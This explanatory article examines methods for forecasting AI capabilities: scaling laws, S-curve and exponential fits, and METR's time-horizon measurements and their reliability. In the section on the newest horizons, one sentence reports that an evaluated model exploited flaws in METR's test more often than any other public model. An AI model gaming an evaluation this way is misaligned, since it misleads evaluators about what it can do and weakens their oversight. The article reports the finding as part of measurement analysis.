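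Differences between training runs may also explain sudden jumps in a task's score. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, studies models that differ only in their random starting values. On some tasks, a few runs learned the skill and the others didn't, with little in between. The share of successful runs changed gradually with scale, although a developer who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump. Measuring that share could therefore give earlier warning, but it requires training each model many times, which is practical only for small models.

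Lourie and colleagues accept both sides' evidence, noting that a different metric sometimes removes a breakthrough and sometimes doesn't. A finer measure is useful for forecasting if it moves early and has a known relationship to the score. Choosing a smooth measure after the jump shows only that such a measure existed. The jump still matters to anyone who needs a complete, correct answer, because a program with one fatal error may be no more useful than one with ten.

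### Wrong answers matter too

The usual way to score a multiple-choice test is to mark a model right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct option 30% gets the question right if it gives the wrong options 25%, 25% and 20%, but gets it wrong if it gives them 40%, 20% and 10%.

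The probability of the correct answer can rise without any gain in knowledge. A small model that hasn't learned to answer with one of the letters A to D might give each letter 2.5% and spread the remaining 90% over other text. A larger model that has learned the format but still can't identify the correct option might give each letter 25%. The probability of the correct letter has increased tenfold, but the expected score is still 25%.

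In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how researchers turn the probability of the correct answer into a multiple-choice score. The relationship between performance and compute weakened at each step, and comparing the correct option with particular wrong ones caused the largest part of the difficulty. An accurate forecast therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change.

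Dividing the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options removes the effect of learning the format. In the example, this share would stay at 25%. But it doesn't show whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one wrong option or divided among several. A forecaster could instead track the gap in probability between the correct option and the most probable wrong option on each question. Narrowing gaps would be a sign of progress even while the model was still choosing wrong answers.

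*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* compared several finer measures, including log-probabilities, loss on several texts and the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of the probabilities. For most of these measures, a logistic function of the measure accounted for more than 95% of the variation in test scores, and the paper concludes that the choice among them matters little. However, the fits included models whose scores had already improved, so they don't show that a developer could have worked out the relationship while every model was still near chance.

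### Fine-tuning small models

Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task can raise its score before ordinary training would. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models of several sizes on different amounts of task data and found that, with more data, scores started to rise in smaller models. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it to models given only a few examples in the prompt.

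In a hypothetical case, scores start to rise at 10^21 training operations when models are fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, at 10^21.5 with 1,000 examples, and at 10^22 with 100. Each tenfold cut in data adds 0.5 to the exponent. A developer who extends this pattern to ten examples in a prompt would expect the rise at 10^22.5 operations, about three times the compute of the largest model needed for the fit.

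Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and a test of grammatical judgement. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would score above chance. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year, so this is up to about ten months' notice. But because larger models had already improved on all four tests, the study couldn't show how often the method would predict a rise that doesn't happen.

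Fine-tuning can also help explain why a score is still at chance. If a small amount of task data quickly raises the score, a lack of relevant training is a likely cause. The Apple researchers trained some of their models only on C4, a collection of web text, and these models scored at chance on code and mathematics tests. Models trained on a mixture that included code and mathematics improved on the same tests. A curve fitted to the C4 models would have been little help in predicting what the same amount of compute could achieve with better data.

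The method requires a safety team to collect examples of the task. If the capability is dangerous, collecting them may be risky, and the fine-tuned model may need strict security. Even without a forecast, the result is useful because it shows what someone with similar data could get an existing model to do.

### Predicting loss first and the score second

Loss changes smoothly with compute, even when a task score doesn't. Many researchers therefore forecast in two steps. They predict the loss from compute with a power law, then convert it to a score, often with a logistic function. The loss may be the model's error on general text or on the correct answers to the test itself. Meta used the second kind for Llama 3, predicting the log-probability of correct answers from compute and then converting that to accuracy with a sigmoid (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). For ARC-Challenge, a set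 of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the final model's score.

Meta learned the conversion h from loss to score using both the small models it trained for the forecast and its older Llama 2 models, which had higher scores. Adding older models is a sensible way to learn the upper part of the curve, but it requires models that have already reached that part. A developer working on a task that no model can do has no such data and must extrapolate h from the early tail. This is the original problem with loss on the horizontal axis instead of log-compute.

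Small errors in predicted loss can also become large errors in the predicted score. In the invented test from the section on log-compute, where the logit is linear in loss, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by 0.9 points when the score is 10%, and by 2.4 points when it is 50%. The loss at a score of 50% is about 1.9, so an error of 0.01 is only about half a percent of the loss.

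*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* argues for skipping the loss step. Its authors trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and modelled each score directly from compute:

-log(score) = A C^(-a)

For multiple-choice tests, they applied this to rescaled scores. Solving for the score gives exp(-A C^(-a)), which is the Gompertz curve from the first section with its ceiling fixed at 100%. They fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then compared its predictions for larger models with those of other methods.

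| Method | Typical error within the fit | Average error on larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple formula | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Direct, formula with a break | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to score | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Two steps, logistic from loss to score | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |

The direct methods did much better, but the comparison is narrow. Their averages match the averages for just five of the study's 12 tests, all multiple-choice. The logistic version of the two-step method also had to estimate a floor and a ceiling from the data, while the simple direct formula had both fixed. Some of the direct formula's advantage may therefore come from knowing the ceiling. A fairer test of the loss step would fix the ceiling in both methods.

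The full set of 12 tests shows more clearly where on the curve the direct forecasts worked. Dividing the average error by the average relative error gives a rough estimate of the larger models' scores, which were about 11% on LBPP (programming problems), 23% on WebQS (question answering), and 33% on HumanEval. These scores are all below 37%, the inflection point of a Gompertz curve, and the average errors on these three tests were under 2 points. On most of the other tests, the models had passed the inflection point. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, where the larger models scored about 58%.

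These results are encouraging, but they cover only models that had started to improve, because the fits left out scores close to chance. When the researchers varied the compute available for the fit, the average relative error of the forecasts fell below 10%, their standard for reliability, only above a threshold that differed from task to task. The two-step methods needed much more compute to meet this standard. A developer can't identify the threshold for a new task this way until results from larger models show which forecasts were accurate.

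### Why many tasks don't follow a simple pattern

Lourie and colleagues are more pessimistic about predicting scores from loss. They found a predictable pattern in only 39% of tasks. They sorted the tasks by eye to avoid relying on one formula, so other researchers might classify some tasks differently.

Some tasks may also look unpredictable because the models cover too little of the curve. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, results from one group of models showed no trend, but results from another group with a wider range of losses showed a clearer one. The 39% figure therefore depends partly on which models researchers tested, and is not an estimate of the share of tasks that larger or more varied experiments could predict.

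The apparent relationship between loss and ability also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection of text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models seemed better at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

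Apple's positive results are compatible with these findings. The Apple researchers used one training recipe and, for their direct forecasts, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Their models could also improve on all 12 tests. Lourie and colleagues included tasks on which larger models got worse, and compared studies that used different prompts and answer options. Together, the results suggest that a developer who keeps the recipe and test constant can often extrapolate a visible trend, but shouldn't expect every task to have one.

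Some decisions don't require extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues cite a study of how to choose training data in which comparing models at one small size worked at least as well as fitting scaling laws. A developer choosing between two datasets only needs to know which will do better, but predicting when a capability will appear requires the curve itself.

### Breaks that lie beyond the data

Even a task with a steady early trend may change course later. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) model such changes in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. Their formula joins power laws at points they call breaks. With one break, it is

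y = a + b C^(-c0) (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(-c1 f)

Here d is the compute at the break and f controls how gradual the break is. The other letters are constants. Caballero and colleagues claim that no one can predict a sufficiently sharp break from points far before it. Lourie and colleagues cite their work to make a similar argument, that developers can't learn from small models what large models will do if one function describes the early part of a curve and another describes the later part.

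The formula shows how little warning there may be. Let y be the error rate on an open-ended test, with a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0 and c1 = 1. The error is then almost 100% well before the break and falls in inverse proportion to compute well after it. The success rate is

1 - (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(-f)

The next table gives this rate for a gradual break, a sharper one and a very sharp one.

| Compute relative to the break | f = 1 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.1 |
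|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 9% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| One-quarter | 20% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| One-half | 33% | 1.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| At the break | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| Ten times | 91% | 90% | 90% |

All three curves reach about 90% accuracy at ten times the break's compute. At one-tenth of the break's compute, an ordinary test would detect successes only on the gradual curve. With 100,000 attempts at that level, a developer could expect two or three successes on the middle curve and none on the sharpest. The same number of attempts at half the break's compute would produce about ten successes on the sharpest curve. Repeated sampling therefore gives some warning of a sharp break, but the warning comes later when the break is sharper.

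Using a formula that allows for breaks doesn't solve this problem. When all the data come from before the break, many values of d and f fit almost equally well. In Apple's tests, the formula with one break had six adjustable numbers, and the simple formula had two. Each gave the smaller error on six of the 12 tests, but the average error was 2.5 points with the break and 2.0 without it. On GSM8K, the error was 8.1 points with the break and 5.6 without it. The extra adjustable numbers can help the formula fit a change in trend that has already begun, but they can also make it fit noise.

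### Forecasting long reinforcement-learning runs

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is the most detailed recent test of sigmoid forecasts. It follows individual training runs instead of comparing finished models, fitting an S-curve in log-compute to the early part of each run and predicting the rest. It measures the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. The runs use up to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the predicted curves closely match the later results.

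"Early" here refers to the run rather than the S-curve. The table gives the study's reported midpoints and, calculated from its fitted curves, the share of the total gain reached by the end of each fit and each forecast. The 8-billion-parameter model appears twice because the researchers also trained it with larger batches (more problems per update).

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | End of fit | Share of gain by then | End of forecast | Share of gain by then |
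|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batches | 2,542 | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, large batches | 10,909 | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |

Every fit in the table used data up to at least three times the midpoint compute, so the forecasts covered only the last 5% to 8% of the gain. For the longest run, that was at most 3 percentage points, so even a forecast of no further improvement would have been off by no more than that. The results support using an S-curve to estimate where a run will level off once it has begun to slow, but they don't test whether the lower half of the curve could predict the upper half.

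The estimated ceiling was stable in this range. For the longest run, the estimate was 64.5% using data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and 65.5% using data from all 100,000. The one-point difference is within the study's two-point margin of error.

A fit that stopped at the midpoint would have been much less certain. The researchers tested the model every 100 training steps, or about every 1,350 GPU-hours, so such a fit would have had only seven results after the initial 1,500 hours. If each result had a standard error of half a point, and the starting score and the form of the curve were known, the Fisher information implies a standard error of at least 12 points for the ceiling, which is six times the study's margin of error.

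Among the same runs, those with standard batches usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were so long that the system had to cut them off. Performance then fell and didn't recover without intervention. A developer can therefore treat a rising share of cut-off answers as a warning that a run may not follow its fitted S-curve. The pass rate alone may not reveal this, because the fit assumes stable training.

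A smooth curve on the held-out problems also doesn't guarantee progress on other tests. In runs with smaller batches, the pass rate on problems similar to the training data kept rising after scores on other mathematics tests had stopped improving. A developer who used that pass rate to predict those scores would have wrongly expected them to keep improving.

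## Have AI time horizons already passed an inflection point?

In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. They dated the curve's inflection point to June 2025. About two weeks after they published this estimate, METR released results for a much stronger model, which allowed an early test of the forecast.

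### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(log h - log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and METR estimates h and β for each model separately. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. This horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1.

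METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. Release date stands in for compute, better methods and everything else that changes over time. The original study found that the horizon had grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows how the change affected four models.

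| Model | First version of the test | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55% between the two versions of the benchmark although the model had not changed, so values from both versions shouldn't be plotted on the same curve. The doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days on the first version to 89 days on the second.

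### An exponential scale for a test score

A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR calculates it from success rates that can't exceed 100%. Suppose a test's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, which is roughly the range of METR's tasks. Suppose also that a model solves every task shorter than its horizon and no others. Its horizon in seconds is then 108,000^S, where S is the share of tasks it solves.

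| Share of tasks solved | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 minutes |
| 60% | 17 minutes |
| 70% | 56 minutes |
| 80% | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 9.4 hours |
| 100% | at least 30 hours |

The horizon doubles with every 6 points on the test, so a steadily rising score makes the horizon grow exponentially. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, finds that accuracy on the largest group of METR's tasks is enough to predict the linear trend in the logarithm of the horizon.

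This doesn't make the trend an illusion, because METR based the scale on human working times and did not choose it to straighten the graph of AI progress. But the scale affects whether an inflection point exists. An exponentially growing horizon has none, while the score it is calculated from must eventually flatten. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the longest ones.

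### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's two models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their horizons came from the first version of the test. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizon itself instead of its logarithm:

h = γ / (1 + exp(-(δ1 d + δ2)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and midpoint. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

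Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't rule out either curve, so they also propose a reason for a plateau. Their second model multiplies two kinds of capability:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base capability comes mainly from larger models and more data. Reasoning capability comes from training a model to work through problems step by step, and is counted only for models trained that way. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

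Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint, then levels off. A series of temporary advances can therefore look like one exponential trend. But the proof assumes a fixed number of advances, so it can't show that reasoning is the last. The researchers acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will.

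They acknowledge other weaknesses. They tested every curve on the data they used to fit it, and their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They also fitted the curves by different criteria, which they say makes the comparison of errors unfair. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says the inflection point has passed, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

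### Why the S-curve had the smaller error

The sum of squared errors in minutes depends mostly on the newest models. A 20% error on GPT-5's time horizon is 28 minutes and adds about 760 to the sum, while a 20% error on GPT-4's is one minute and adds about 1.

Refitting METR's exponential to the same 15 horizons gives almost exactly the published error of 340. More than 90% of that error comes from the four newest models, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which all lie above the exponential. The exponential fit poorly because recent progress had been faster than the long-run trend, so its error is not a good reason to expect a plateau.

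The S-curve could follow the recent rise because its errors on older models had so little effect on the fit. It puts GPT-4's horizon at under half a minute, less than a tenth of METR's value, but this error adds little to the total when errors are measured in squared minutes. On a logarithmic scale, it would be one of the largest errors in the fit.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point, so if time horizons had already passed that point, their doubling time should have been getting longer for years. Instead, METR found that on the first version of the test, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period but every 109 days from 2024 on.

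Part of the gap between 27 and 340 arises because METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues scored it on errors in minutes. An exponential fitted to minimise errors in minutes has an error of a little under 100. The S-curve still fits better, though it has three parameters and the exponential has two.

Ge and colleagues' other results show the same problem. When they used exponential functions for base and reasoning capability, the squared error was 2,875. That model is the same as METR's exponential when γ2 is zero, so a fit that minimised errors in minutes would have had a squared error of at most 340. Ge and colleagues instead fitted it to AI models' success on individual tasks.

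A typical miss of 5 minutes is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 68 to 281 minutes. The models attempted the same tasks, so some of this error affects them all alike, and comparisons between them are more reliable than the interval suggests. Still, a curve that passes this close to such uncertain estimates is probably fitting some noise.

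### The ceiling and the next models

Ge and colleagues show the ceiling of their curve only in graphs, but it can be estimated, because it is twice the curve's height at the inflection point, 6 June 2025. In METR's first test, o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had one of 109 minutes. The curve was a little above 100 minutes at the inflection point, so its ceiling must be about three and a half hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the fit, had reached about four-fifths of that ceiling.

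Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling on the same version of the test, with a horizon of 4.8 hours. METR added this result on 19 December 2025, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That was nearly seven weeks before Ge and colleagues' preprint, but Opus 4.5 isn't among the preprint's 15 models. The confidence interval for its horizon runs from under two hours to 21 hours, so this result alone doesn't refute the ceiling. But adding it to the data removes most of the support for an S-curve, because the squared errors of the best exponential and the best S-curve, both fitted to horizons measured in minutes, then differ by only about 1%.

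METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the preprint. The model's estimated time horizon, after a later correction, was just under 12 hours. This estimate is from the second version of the test, on which most recent models had longer horizons than on the first. With the second version's values for o3 and GPT-5, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about five and a half hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's estimate. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so only its lower end is compatible with the ceiling.

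Ge and colleagues' second model predicted a later plateau, but its forecast also proved too low. It had time horizons staying near METR's long-run exponential until July 2026, when that line reaches about five hours.

The exponential was also too low. Extended to February 2026, it gives a horizon of about three hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median in February, and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

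As an earlier section showed, fitted inflection points tend to fall close to the present. This one fell five and a half months before the last model in the data. The next results contradicted the ceiling, but they don't show that horizons will keep growing exponentially.

### How reliable are the newest horizons?

The measurements have become less reliable as models have approached the limits of the test. In March 2026, METR (2026) analyzed the assumptions behind its estimates. It had just corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR found several other choices that affect the result for Opus 4.6.

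One is the logistic curve itself, which predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the fit makes the whole curve less steep, which raises the 50% horizon. If Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it had performed better.

Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowers the estimate to 7.2 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Errors in estimated task lengths probably inflate the estimate too, perhaps by enough to justify a 30% cut, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. When METR introduced the second version, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. None of these corrections alone would bring the estimate for Opus 4.6 below five and a half hours,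 but several together could.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, METR (2026) found that the model exploited flaws in the test more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on how evaluators count those attempts.

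When AI models near the limit of a test, a graph of their scores levels off, but METR's time horizon estimates become very uncertain instead. An actual slowdown in progress could then be hard to see in METR's graph.

METR released another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on it. The update adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

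Evidence from inside AI companies also points to rapid progress. Another METR report from that month, covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, not time horizons, but it covers a period when Ge and colleagues' first curve was flattening.

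OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates on the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these figures into METR's formula, with each group at its middle length on a log scale, gives rough time horizons:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
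|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon barely grew. Both are extrapolations to tasks shorter than most or all of those in the two groups, so the 80% figures are especially rough. They are consistent, however, with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work has grown far more slowly than METR's trend suggests. On METR's own tests, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. A slowdown could therefore appear at one level of reliability or on one kind of work but not on another.

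### Four trends through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, tests how much we can learn about the shape of the trend from the second version's results. METR's formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The reanalysis gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on a random component. This is reasonable, because models often succeed every time on some tasks and never on others of similar length.

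The reanalysis then fits four trends in ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon. The linear trend means exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic trend accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. The table shows each trend's forecast of when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

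| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Each interval assumes that its trend is correct, so none covers uncertainty about which trend to use. They are also too narrow because the reanalysis treats the estimated human times as exact.

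The saturating forecast needs particular caution because early data usually don't set an upper limit on the ceiling. A forecast that the horizon will almost certainly never reach a month therefore probably depends heavily on which values the analyst considered likely beforehand. This S-curve also differs from Ge and colleagues' because it applies to the logarithm of the horizon. If that logarithm follows an S-curve, the horizon in hours keeps accelerating for a while after the inflection point on the log scale.

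In a comment, Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the reanalysis had left out models from before the second version of the test, and suggested that some of the trends would fit those models poorly. The updated reanalysis includes them, and the four trends still fit about equally well, though all fit poorly around a visible bend in the data near 2024.

METR's explanation for not using a logistic trend partly supports the reanalysis. METR says a logistic fits poorly because growth hasn't slowed, and adds that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The second reason is stronger, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling also fits exponential data well.

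### Forecasts of acceleration have the same weakness

Forecasters can also fit curves that bend upwards, and early data constrain those just as poorly. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, an online post written after GPT-5's release, fitted

h = A / (T - t)^q

where t is the date and T is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. With q = 1, T was 6 November 2025. With q = 2 it was May 2026, and with q = 5 it was December 2027. The post reported a much smaller squared error than for an exponential.

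A reader found the same mismatch that affects Ge and colleagues' comparison. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared errors on the original scale. When both were fitted in the same way, the exponential fitted better, with an error of 0.107 compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author agreed and corrected the post. The same mistake had favoured a plateau in one analysis and an explosion in the other, because both comparisons penalised the exponential for missing the newest models.

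The difficulty resembles the one with ceilings. The hyperbola's current growth rate is q/(T - t), so a curve with q = 2 that becomes infinite in two years is growing at the same rate today as one with q = 4 that does so in four. They differ in how quickly the growth rate is rising, which is much harder to measure. If q and T increase together without limit, the curve approaches an exponential. The reanalysis of METR's data also included a hyperbolic model, and its estimate of T hardly moved from the range assumed at the start.

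Epoch AI ran a better test of accelerating curves in April 2026. It fitted eight trends to early data, used them to predict results over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of its four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth, a set of unusual coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools.

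This is good evidence that progress sped up after 2023. It also counts against Ge and colleagues' first curve, which requires growth in the logarithm of the horizon to keep slowing. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The split between reasoning and other models was also much easier to choose once reasoning models appeared. None of the eight trends could level off, so the test doesn't compare acceleration with an approaching plateau.

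### Expecting the trend to last as long again

The blogger Scott Alexander offers a default forecast for people who don't trust any of these curves. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he applies Lindy's Law, introduced earlier, to AI. If the trend began in 2019, it has lasted about seven years, so he would expect it to last seven more. He gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

Those numbers follow from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it continues for at least x more is

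T / (T + x)

With T = 7, the trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years. The median is seven more years, with a 5% chance that the trend ends within about four and a half months and a 5% chance that it lasts at least another 133 years. The average is infinite, so "about as long again" has to mean the median.

The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else about the trend, but AI forecasters know something about chip production, spending and the cost of data centres. Alexander agrees that an explicit model of these things would be better, and recommends the rule only to people who treat AI progress as a black box.

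The answer also depends on which trend the forecaster means. The faster trend that began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024 had lasted about two years by autumn 2026, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within two more. Even if everyone agreed that the trend would last seven more years, the rule couldn't be used to predict how fast horizons will grow in that time. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every seven months, they would reach about 25 years of full-time human work, but they would reach more than 4,000 years if they doubled every 4.3 months, the reanalysis's estimate for its linear trend.

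Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend changes shape, so the 22% covers any change within two years, not only a plateau. A trend can also change by speeding up, as this one did in 2024.
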